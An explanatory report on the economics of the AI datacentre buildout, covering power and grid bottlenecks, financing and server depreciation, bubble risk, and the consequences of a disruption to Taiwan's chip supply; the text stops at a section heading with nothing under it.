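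Even 1,000 TWh would be a small share of world electricity supply, but the demand is hard to meet because so much of it arrives in a few places at once. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about as much as the United Kingdom uses at its peak, according to 金融界. In some of the fastest-growing markets, the planned datacentres would need more power than the entire market's current peak demand.

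### The queue for a grid connection

A developer that wants grid power first tells the utility how much it needs and where. Engineers then model whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load on the worst day of the year. If they couldn't, the utility has to add equipment, and sometimes a new line or power plant, before it can connect the site. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of datacentres in northern Virginia, said that big new sites there could wait up to seven years to be connected.

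Grid connection queues overstate real demand, because applying is cheap and developers often apply in several places for one project. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. More than 87% of it was for datacentres. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, estimate that 311 GW of the datacentre requests are "phantom" demand. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a datacentre forecast built from satellite images and local filings. Their estimate leaves about 46 GW of real datacentre requests, still more than half the state's record demand.

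A Texas law signed in June 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants for grid connections to show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for the grid study and agree to cut their power use in emergencies. Speculative requests have slowed. For real projects, the agreement to cut power use may matter most, because a grid has spare capacity for most of the year. A datacentre that can switch to batteries or generators during the few hours when power is scarcest could connect before the utility has finished every upgrade. The IEA recommends such arrangements.

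### Gas turbines and transformers

Some developers build their own gas power plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. Gas looks set to supply about 60% of US datacentres' electricity by 2030, counting both grid and on-site generation, according to Kitson.

Electricity from an on-site plant usually costs more, but leaving servers idle can cost more still. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity for a 1 GW site averaging 70% of its capacity costs about $490 million. The site's servers cost around $30 billion, so if they last five years, each idle month wastes about $500 million. An owner who has already bought the servers could therefore pay double for a year's electricity and break even by starting one month sooner.

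An on-site plant also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA estimates that developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the site uses. The owner also needs batteries, because the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of its maximum within a second, faster than a turbine can follow. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power at datacentres by 2030. If that figure includes the spare generators, the plants could supply sites drawing roughly 9–21 GW. Only about a fifth of the US projects the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building.

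Gas turbines are now scarce. Orders rose by 70% in 2025. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most large gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). The company planned to make about 20 GW a year by then, so the backlog was nearly six years of output. Its order book for all equipment and services had reached $197 billion by the end of September (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026).

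In mid-2025, large power transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission lines and the site, took about two and a half years to arrive, by industry estimates. A chart in IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks that take years to clear. A datacentre needs most of these at once, so a developer that finds turbines can still be delayed by another shortage.

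Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, one of the Stargate sites for OpenAI, ran into several of these problems one after another. The plan relied on two on-site gas plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter air rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons. One application listed 34 turbines of two models, depending on which the developer could buy.

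In April 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also run on gas, and the site still had no pipeline. The state had refused to let one cross its land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect its first power in 2029.

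### Delayed and cancelled projects

Several organisations count US projects facing local opposition. Heatmap, a climate news site, found two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, as cited in Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The 2026 figures come from two other trackers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) cover the first half of the year, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the firm Relae's count for the third quarter.

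| Period in 2026 | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Value, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | blocked or delayed | at least 75 | 130 |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | blocked or delayed | 45 | 68 |
| July–September | Relae | cancelled | 16 | 64 |

Relae leaves out delays, so the fall from 75 to 16 doesn't mean opposition is fading. Relae counted seven in the third quarter of 2025. Some projects may also appear in both of the first two rows if a delay lasted into the second quarter.

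It is hard to say how much capacity these projects would have added. Relae's $64 billion would pay for 1.3–1.8 GW at the costs estimated earlier if it includes chips, but could pay for more than 5 GW if it covers only buildings. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* reports that developers planned to start $160 billion of US projects in the fourth quarter, though some of those will slip too.

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 cancelled projects, seven by refusing permission and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. State laws have had less effect so far. Legislators filed more than 300 datacentre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and in 14 states they proposed a moratorium, a temporary ban on new sites. Maine came closest to enacting one, but its governor vetoed it in April, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 MW of datacentre capacity planned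 in the whole state. After the November elections, some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium. That would disrupt the buildout far more than any local ban, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Many datacentres are late for more ordinary reasons. According to the research firm Sightline, more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 ran late (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). In February, *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) reported the first fall in US datacentre construction since 2020. In April, Sightline estimated that only 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the US in 2026 was under construction, and several news outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's capacity was delayed or cancelled.

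Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is badly wrong. Satellite images show that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Many of the missing projects were press releases from new developers with no customer, financing or equipment, and careful forecasters had not expected them in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the hyperscalers' own North American sites by only about 1%, and for rented sites by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis profits if people distrust rival forecasts, but it also gives many examples of real delays.

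The developer of a New Jersey site for Nebius, which rents out AI servers, promised the first 50 MW building in four months and 100 MW by the end of 2025. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrics took longer than putting up the shell. By mid-December the site had about 25 MW running. The first building took ten or eleven months to complete, which is still very fast.

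Power and construction will probably keep delaying individual sites by months or years, and they make the highest forecasts for 2030 harder to believe. But a general halt looks unlikely while companies can move their chips to sites that are ready. In October, Microsoft cut its capex guidance by $5 billion, or about 3%, because some suppliers were late. It didn't name them, but it rents capacity from Nebius and similar companies. The cut was close in size to the small revisions SemiAnalysis had made. TSMC's teams, who visit US sites for their own reasons, also found the cloud companies well prepared.

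### Where the money comes from

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Most of that fall came after June 2026, when the yearly figure was still $150.6 billion. Another drop as large as the one since June would make it negative. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

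Epoch AI had projected that the five hyperscalers' capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, based on trends since 2023, with cash capex growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. It expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year. Both reached it sooner, although a European fine and a large build-up of TPU inventory worsened Alphabet's figures that quarter.

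The four companies' operations brought in roughly $700 billion over the last year. If that grows by 23% in 2027 and their capex reaches $1 trillion, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, they will need about $140 billion from elsewhere, before paying any dividends. Companies of this size can borrow that much. By 2030, the same growth would give them about $1.6 trillion a year, enough to cover capex near the middle of the range estimated earlier for worldwide spending. At 10% growth they would have only about $1 trillion. Whether the buildout can pay for itself therefore depends on how much new income the datacentres bring in.

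Borrowing has already risen. According to Bank of America, the five hyperscalers sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Oracle, which has the least spare cash of the five, said in February 2026 that it would raise $45–50 billion during the year from lenders and shareholders. The IEA thinks datacentre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own cash, which makes the buildout sensitive to market conditions.

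The five companies have committed to much more through $1.3 trillion of leases that haven't started and don't yet count as debt. A company that needs less compute can stop buying servers within a year or so, but it still owes rent on a building for the rest of the lease. The landlord usually relies on that rent to repay its own debts. If a tenant with weak finances stops paying, the loss falls on the landlord's lenders or whoever guaranteed the lease.

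### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chip companies also help pay for the chips they sell. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems, but in February 2026 it put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs 6 GW of AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud computing that runs on Nvidia chips.

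Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. It has $2.5 billion less cash and owns $10 billion of shares in the developer. This is a very good deal if the developer succeeds, but if it fails, the shares are worth nothing and the chipmaker has in effect given away chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, after reporting a large profit on them.

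These deals let the developer buy more chips than its revenue could support, which makes chip sales a worse guide to what users will pay for. The deals don't create demand by themselves, because the developer still needs users. They also mean that one failure would hurt several companies. For Nvidia, the sums are still small compared with its sales of over $100 billion a quarter.

### How long do servers last?

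Most of these companies report large profits even as their cash runs down, because they pay for a server when they buy it but depreciation spreads the cost over the years they expect to use it. The table shows $100 billion of servers that bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Written off over | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit | Value left in the accounts after three years |
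|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 33.3 | –3.3 | 0 |
| Four years | 25.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Six years | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50 |

The cash is the same in every row. If the servers earn nothing after the third year, the owner loses $10 billion whichever depreciation period it chose, but with the six-year period it first reports a $40 billion profit and then a $50 billion loss. If the servers keep earning $30 billion a year for six years, the owner makes $80 billion in total.

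Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips are useful for only two or three years, and that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five because AI was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half.

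Burry's critics can point to old chips that still earn money. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw about 1,400 watts, and that electricity costs about $1,000 a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. If the owner rents the chip out for $2 an hour, 70% of the time, it brings in about $12,000 a year. Counting electricity alone, switching it off would save money only if the rent fell below about 16 cents an hour. The calculation is different at a site with no spare power, where an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn more.

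A six-year working life for a server therefore looks plausible, especially while new chips are scarce. Writing off the same amount each year is harder to justify. If a server's income falls by 30% a year, it earns about three-quarters of its six-year total in the first three years, but the owner has deducted only half of its cost by then. This overstates early profits and understates later ones, even if the server does last six years.

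The useful life of servers matters more as spending grows. If the four largest companies spend 65% of this year's capex on servers, as Alphabet does, they are buying about $475 billion worth. Those servers will reduce profits by $79 billion a year if the companies write them off over six years, or by $158 billion a year over three. A glut of new chips could also push down rents and shorten the useful lives of old chips just when sales were weakening.

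### What revenue would justify the spending?

The world is spending roughly $1 trillion on AI datacentres in 2026. If 68% of that goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last 20, the owners need about $179 billion a year for the equipment and $38 billion a year for the buildings to recover the money and give investors a return of 10% a year. If electricity, staff, research and other running costs take 40% of revenue, the datacentres have to bring in about $360 billion a year.

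The figure falls to about $320 billion if equipment lasts six years and rises to nearly $520 billion if it lasts three. Each further year of spending adds to the total, so the middle case's $6.4 trillion of spending from 2026 to 2030 would need about $2.3 trillion a year by 2031, nearly 2% of the world's current economic output.

The next table gives actual revenue in late 2026. OpenAI's figure is from The Wall Street Journal, as reported by Fortune in December, and the combined figure is from the writer Benjamin Todd. The cloud figures are rough estimates based on 2025 revenue and growth since then. Chittum reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year and that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. The estimate for Amazon's AWS is based on assumed growth of 30%.

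| Business | Date | Revenue at a yearly rate, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | end of November | about 50 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | July | about 100 |
| Google Cloud | third quarter | over 120 |
| Microsoft Azure | third quarter | about 130 |
| AWS | third quarter | about 170 |

If OpenAI's revenue was no higher in July than in November, Anthropic's was at least $50 billion. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Adding up the whole table would count some money twice, because the AI developers spend much of their revenue on cloud services. The total would also include much cloud revenue that has nothing to do with AI.

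A fairer test compares the growth in cloud revenue with the datacentres already running. The three cloud businesses bring in about $140 billion a year more than they did a year ago. Many of the datacentres behind that growth date from 2025, when the world spent $565 billion on datacentres, by the IEA's count. At the same rates of return, that spending has to bring in about $205 billion a year. Growth at other cloud companies and better advertising at Meta and Google cover part of the gap. On this rough comparison, the 2025 spending may well pay off, but companies have nearly doubled their spending since, so the new revenue has to keep growing very quickly.

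### Is it a bubble?

Investors became much less sure of this during the autumn. After its October results, Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value in its worst trading day ever, and Amazon fell by about 7%, according to Chittum. AI spending was one cause, and a slowdown in Google's search business was another. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, The Next Web reported. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and technology shares dropped again on 4 December.

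Those who call the boom a bubble often compare it with telecoms around 2000. Telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because of a false claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products. Traffic grew quickly, but engineers learned to send far more data through each fibre, so most of the new cable lay unused and prices collapsed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

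AI could follow the same course if its running costs fall faster than people find new uses for it. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. So far new uses have absorbed these savings, because AI agents and video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If new uses stopped keeping up, owners would have too many servers. Those servers would be obsolete by the time demand caught up, unlike unused fibre, which was still usable when traffic caught up years later.

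The AI developers' finances are another weak point. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly. To meet its huge computing commitments, OpenAI needs much more revenue or more money from investors.

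However, customers are using the capacity. Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply, and Amazon thinks AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS and Alphabet each have a backlog of more than $560 billion in signed orders. The main spenders also had profitable businesses before the boom, unlike many telecoms companies in the dot-com boom. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment relative to depreciation is higher than at the dot-com peak, but that the financing is not yet as fragile. In 2021 the companies in the S&P 500 share index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak, though they have been running that cushion down since.

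The order backlogs are weaker evidence than they look. In January 2026 Microsoft said that about 45% of its $625 billion backlog came from OpenAI, which loses money and so needs to keep raising funds to meet its commitments. Demand above supply is also less convincing when investors are paying part of the customers' bills. The growth in cloud revenue is better evidence, because some of it comes from other businesses that are paying with their own money.

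According to S&P Global, investment cycles turn when the return on the next investment no longer covers the cost of financing it. Outsiders can't see that return directly, but they can track several things that depend on it.

| What to watch | Would suggest a bubble | Would suggest lasting demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for older chips | fall towards the cost of electricity | stay high after newer chips become plentiful |
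| Cloud revenue | slows while new sites open | speeds up when late sites open |
| AI developers' bills | new investors keep paying them | revenue covers them |
| Order backlogs | large customers delay or renegotiate | more orders come from other industries |
| Server lifetimes | companies shorten them or take large losses | servers still earn well in their fifth and sixth years |

In late 2026, most of the evidence on cloud revenue suggests that demand will last, while the AI developers' bills are the clearest warning sign. Demand could last and the companies building the datacentres could still get into financial trouble, as happened in telecoms, where traffic kept growing after the network builders had gone bankrupt.

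A loss of investor confidence would affect companies very unevenly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could together still spend about $700 billion a year without borrowing, close to their total spending for 2026, if their shareholders let them. OpenAI, Oracle and companies that rent out chips, such as CoreWeave, depend much more on outside money and would probably have to cut spending first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would then lose some of their largest customers and scale back their own plans too.

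## What would happen if chips from Taiwan stopped arriving?

A blockade of Taiwan could stop most new AI chips within weeks, whereas a loss of investor confidence would slow the buildout over several quarters. Roughly 90% of the world's AI accelerators come from the island. Existing datacentres would keep running, but after two years without Taiwanese chips the world would have about a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had. TSMC's new fabs in Arizona and Japan won't reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan much before about 2030, mainly because TSMC still does nearly all of its advanced packaging there.

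### How much comes from Taiwan?

Published figures for Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips vary from about 60% to over 90%, mostly because they count different things. Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62% for the most advanced logic chips, based on factory capacity in 2024. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites an older TrendForce estimate that gave Taiwan 68% of capacity at 16 nanometres and below, but 80% at nodes that use EUV. SemiAnalysis puts Taiwan's share of advanced-node capacity at over 90%.

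The higher figures are the better guide for AI, because a count of all advanced capacity includes fabs where Intel and Samsung make their own products and few accelerators. TSMC makes nearly all accelerators, and over 90% of its total capacity is in Taiwan. Its packaging is probably even more concentrated there. TSMC also makes base dies for some high-bandwidth memory, so even memory stacks from South Korea can depend on Taiwan.

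Forecasts for 2030 vary for the same reason. In March 2025 TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030, with the US at 22% (Evertiq, 2025). SemiMedia gives a TrendForce estimate of 28% for the US. Taiwan's economics ministry expects 85% of production below 5 nanometres to be in Taiwan in 2030 and 15% in the US, moving to 80% and 20% by 2036 (TrendForce, 2026). These percentages cover only the two countries, so they aren't shares of world output. The ministry's forecast is still more useful for AI chips, because TrendForce's "advanced" category includes much older nodes.

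Most of the new packaging capacity is also going to Taiwan. TSMC is expanding a site in Chiayi, in the south of the island, whose infrastructure should be complete by 2031, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

### How supply could stop

The durations here are rough estimates for deliveries of AI chips.

| Cause | How long deliveries might stop |
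|---|---|
| Earthquake | hours to weeks |
| Loss of imported gas or helium | not at first, then until shipments return and fabs restart |
| Partial quarantine | irregular delays |
| Full blockade | the blockade itself, plus up to about five months |
| Invasion | months, or many years if the fabs are damaged |

Earthquakes are the most frequent of these threats and have so far been the least serious. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake in 1999 cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu, and most of them took a week or two to recover. In April 2024 another large earthquake hit the east coast, and TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), because it struck close to the leading-edge fabs in Tainan.

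Gas is a bigger weakness. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, and stores only about 11 days' supply. Fabs also use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and nobody can stockpile it for long because liquid helium slowly boils away.

China could disrupt Taiwan's chip production without stopping every ship. It might declare that all traffic to the island must pass a Chinese customs inspection, then hold up some vessels and let others through. Finished chips mostly leave by air, but gas and bulk chemicals arrive by sea, so a quarantine limited to ships would still threaten production. Bloomberg Economics thinks China would probably patrol the air too, and might make planes land in China for inspection.

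Bloomberg Economics expects that in a full blockade, stocks of chips outside Taiwan would run out within weeks. Once the blockade ended, deliveries would resume quickly if the fabs had kept working. If the fabs had stopped and lost the wafers in progress, new wafers would take a little over five months to become finished chips. A three-month blockade could therefore stop deliveries for more than eight months.

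An invasion could do much more lasting damage. Many military targets are close to fabs, cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' power and water, and engineers might not come to work. Bloomberg Economics considers a few months of fighting plausible, but the disruption could outlast the fighting if the fabs were destroyed, because TSMC would have to rebuild them with machines from toolmakers that already have long queues.

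Bloomberg Economics considers both an invasion and a full blockade unlikely for now. It thinks the most likely path over the next five years is a further rise in tension, which would cost the world about 0.2% of GDP in the first year and leave chip supplies mostly intact.

### The Middle East conflict in 2026

The war in the Middle East recently tested how Taiwan copes with losing some of its imports. Qatar normally supplies about a third of Taiwan's LNG and a similar share of the world's helium. In April Huang, TSMC's finance chief, warned that certain chemicals and gases would probably cost more, which might reduce profits, though it was too early to say by how much (TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). He expected no disruption in the near term. TSMC had safety stocks and several suppliers of helium and hydrogen in different regions, and the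 government had secured enough LNG to last until at least May.

| 2026 | TSMC's revenue, $ billion | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 35.9 | 66.2% |
| Second quarter | 40.2 | 67.7% |
| Third quarter | 46.7 | 66.4% |

The conflict had no visible effect on output. TSMC's revenue in the first eight months of 2026 was 39.3% higher than a year earlier (TSMC, 2026). *Foundry 2.0* reports that the company had raised wafer prices by more than 5%, which explains some of the increase (Zeng, 2026). But TSMC's fabs were also slightly busier in the second quarter than in the first, so it wasn't short of gas or helium.

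Costs are harder to judge. The company's margin fell in the third quarter, but 张 reported that Huang attributed this to the start of 2-nanometre production. Huang did not mention the Middle East when he explained margins in July or October, so any extra cost was probably small.

In July the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. The economics ministry dismissed the warning and defended the supply chain's resilience, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). TSMC's results support the ministry's view when only one region's exports are at risk and tankers can still come from elsewhere. They are little evidence of resilience to a blockade, which would stop tankers from everywhere.

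### What a war or blockade would cost

The best-known estimate is from Bloomberg Economics, which in January 2024 put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP (reprinted in The Day as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*). The February 2026 update puts the loss at $10.6 trillion in the first year. Many other publications repeat the number, including USIP's *Costly Conflict* and Dobell's *What a Taiwan war would mean* (2026), but add no evidence of their own.

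| First-year loss of GDP | War between the US and China | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| US | 6.6% | 3.2% |

A blockade of Taiwan would cost the world about $5.9 trillion. A war would reduce GDP by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan, because both countries are close to the fighting and make so many electronics.

Bloomberg Economics models three kinds of damage, one of which is the loss of chips. It assumes that factories cut output in line with their chip supply, because a car or phone that lacks one chip can't be finished. A blockade would reduce the output of advanced electronics by 60%, and of cars and other products that use older chips by 30%. In a war, these cuts would be 75% and 65% respectively outside China, because China would also stop exporting its own chips and manufacturers elsewhere would lose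 Taiwanese materials and packaging. Bloomberg Economics then traces the effects on other industries, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers.

The model assumes that the US and China would stop trading completely in a war and put 50% tariffs on each other's goods in a blockade. A war would also close ports across East Asia. Where an industry suffers from both chip shortages and lost exports, the model counts only the larger effect. It also assumes a financial market shock similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

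That last assumption looks mild because share prices now depend heavily on AI, and Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that a crash could be worse than its model implies. The model also leaves out shortages of critical minerals from China, attacks on the US or Chinese mainland and the use of nuclear weapons. In an extreme case where every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP.

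Other assumptions could make the estimate too high. For simplicity, Bloomberg Economics assumes that the war and the blockade each last a year, though it thinks either would probably end sooner. Companies might also have larger stocks of chips than the model assumes. But the figures cover only the first year, and if the fabs were destroyed, the shortage would continue for many more years.

Another research firm, Rhodium Group, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or other international responses. Rhodium, quoted in the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*, warned that important data on chip supply chains aren't public and that trade models often miss disruption to flows of people and ideas. The gap between $2 trillion and $5.9 trillion suggests how uncertain these estimates are.

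### What would happen to AI compute?

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 100 when deliveries from Taiwan stop, and that it would otherwise have kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2022. Assume also that old chips keep running and that the rest of the world still delivers its planned share of new ones.

| Share of new supply lost | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
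|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 1,089 |
| 62% | 187 | 476 |
| 90% | 123 | 199 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

With 90% of new supply gone, the world would have 37% of the expected compute after one year and 18% after two. The 62% row uses Taiwan's share of all advanced chips, which is lower than its share of accelerators. If compute would otherwise have grown only 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for quarterly sales, the 90% loss would leave 46% after one year and 24% after two.

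Chips already sold but not yet switched on would reduce the shortfall at first. If they kept installations going at the normal rate for three months, the world would have 47% of the expected compute after one year, but still only 21% after two. A war would probably be worse than the table indicates, because it would also disrupt South Korea's memory exports.

AI services would therefore not stop, and developers could keep finding ways to do more with each chip. But their computing capacity would stop growing as planned, and the companies counting on the most growth would suffer most. Suppose two developers each expect to have 6 million H100-equivalents in a year. One has 4 million running and 2 million on order, while the other has 1 million running and 5 million on order. If 90% of the orders fail to arrive, the first would have 4.2 million and the second 1.5 million.

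The first developer is worse off than it planned but now has almost three times as much compute as its rival. Rents for old accelerators would rise, which would help their owners and hurt developers that rent by the hour. Companies that had leased datacentres but not yet filled them would owe rent on empty buildings. Nvidia and AMD would have very little to sell.

### Would fabs in Arizona and Japan help?

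TSMC's Arizona site accounted for only about 4% of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC expected the site's output to grow 1.8-fold this year, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan (Newswav's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*). The site's process is advanced enough to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 3-nanometre fabs in Arizona and Japan will matter mainly from 2028 and 2029, because a new fab takes about a year to reach full output (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and CapEx, buoyed by 'multiyear AI megatrend'* (2026)). The ministry estimates that the Japanese fab would add only 1–2 percentage points to the overseas share.

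In an emergency, Arizona could supply most of the logic dies for AI by 2030 if phone and PC makers gave up their share. If world output of advanced wafers doubles from Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 million in 2025, and the US makes 15% of it, American fabs will produce about 1.1 million wafers a year. Adding 25 GW of AI capacity a year, the middle case used earlier for spending, would take about 600,000 wafers for the accelerators alone, or 1.5 million on Patel's wider count.

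Those dies would still need packaging. At 15 accelerators per packaging wafer, 25 GW a year needs about 70,000 packaging wafers a month, slightly more than TSMC's entire packaging capacity at the end of 2025. TSMC was only due to begin building its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. Until it opens, TSMC has to send dies back to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, which a blockade would prevent. Intel and other packaging companies could take some of the work, but a chip designed for one company's packaging has to be modified before it can use another's.

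TSMC's Arizona site also relies on people in Taiwan. About 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis, and in mid-2024 about half of the 2,200 staff in Arizona had come from there. An established production line could probably run for some time without help from Taiwan, especially now that its yields are good. Starting up a new fab or fixing an unfamiliar defect without that help would be much harder.

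TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan because the fab has to work closely with its researchers. Taiwan's government also requires TSMC's overseas fabs to stay two generations behind the company's newest technology at home, under a rule known as N-2 that officials described in late 2025. When Arizona starts 3-nanometre production in 2027, it will be one generation behind if N2 and the later A16 count as the same generation, or two if they count separately. The delay matters less for AI than for phones because accelerators often use an older node.

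### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. It refers to the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, because China would damage its own economy by attacking and the US couldn't accept losing the fabs. The blockade estimate supports the first reason. In it, China loses 8.9% of its GDP, nearly three times the American loss, and most of the damage comes from missing chips.

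However, that estimate assumes China loses access to Taiwan's chips along with everyone else. If China controlled what left the island, it might let through the chips its own factories need, provided Taiwan was willing to keep making them. A blockade would also harm China less as it makes more of its own chips. It might even eventually see cutting off American AI developers as a reason to impose one.

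It is also unclear how much economic losses matter to China's leaders. Xi Jinping has tied unification to the Communist Party's legitimacy, and a war would be ruinous for China even if Taiwan made no chips. China also didn't invade in the decades before TSMC led the industry, so the lack of an attack since then is weak evidence that the chips prevented one. The chips probably help deter an attack, but military risk and the chance of American intervention look more important.

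Some Americans see their country's reliance on Taiwan's chips as a danger, and *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns that it could trap the US. Many people in Taiwan fear the opposite, that the US will lose interest in defending the island once it has enough fabs of its own.

Colley Hwang, president of the Taiwanese technology publisher Digitimes, thinks this fear is misplaced (Taipei Times, 2024). Haver Analytics argues that overseas fabs even strengthen Taiwan's position, because the most advanced research and trial production stay on the island. The Stimson Center also expects the American fabs to reduce Taiwan's strategic advantage only slightly.

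The planned numbers mostly support them. TSMC has announced 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the US would never build that many (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). But if Arizona gets enough packaging capacity to supply American AI developers and the military in an emergency, the US could lose one of its most urgent reasons to protect the fabs while most production is still in Taiwan. It would still have other reasons, such as Apple, which could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, according to Bloomberg's analysts.

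The US government wants to go much further than TSMC's current plans. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the US make half of the chips it uses, and Taiwan refused (Taipei Times, 2025). In January 2026 he said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's supply chain to the US. That would weaken the shield considerably, but the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to move to the US by the end of Donald Trump's term in January 2029 (Focus Taiwan, *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029*, 2026).

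## How do governments use the chokepoints, and can China build its own supply chain?

A government can cut another country off from chips by using a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can restrict everyone downstream. Since 2022 the US has used its hold over chips and chipmaking tools to slow China's progress in AI, and China has responded by restricting rare earths and other materials. China now makes usable AI accelerators of its own, but Huawei, its largest designer, will produce less than 4% as much compute in 2026 as Nvidia. Chinese developers still rely heavily on foreign chips, many of them in datacentres outside China.

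### How a US rule reaches a foreign company

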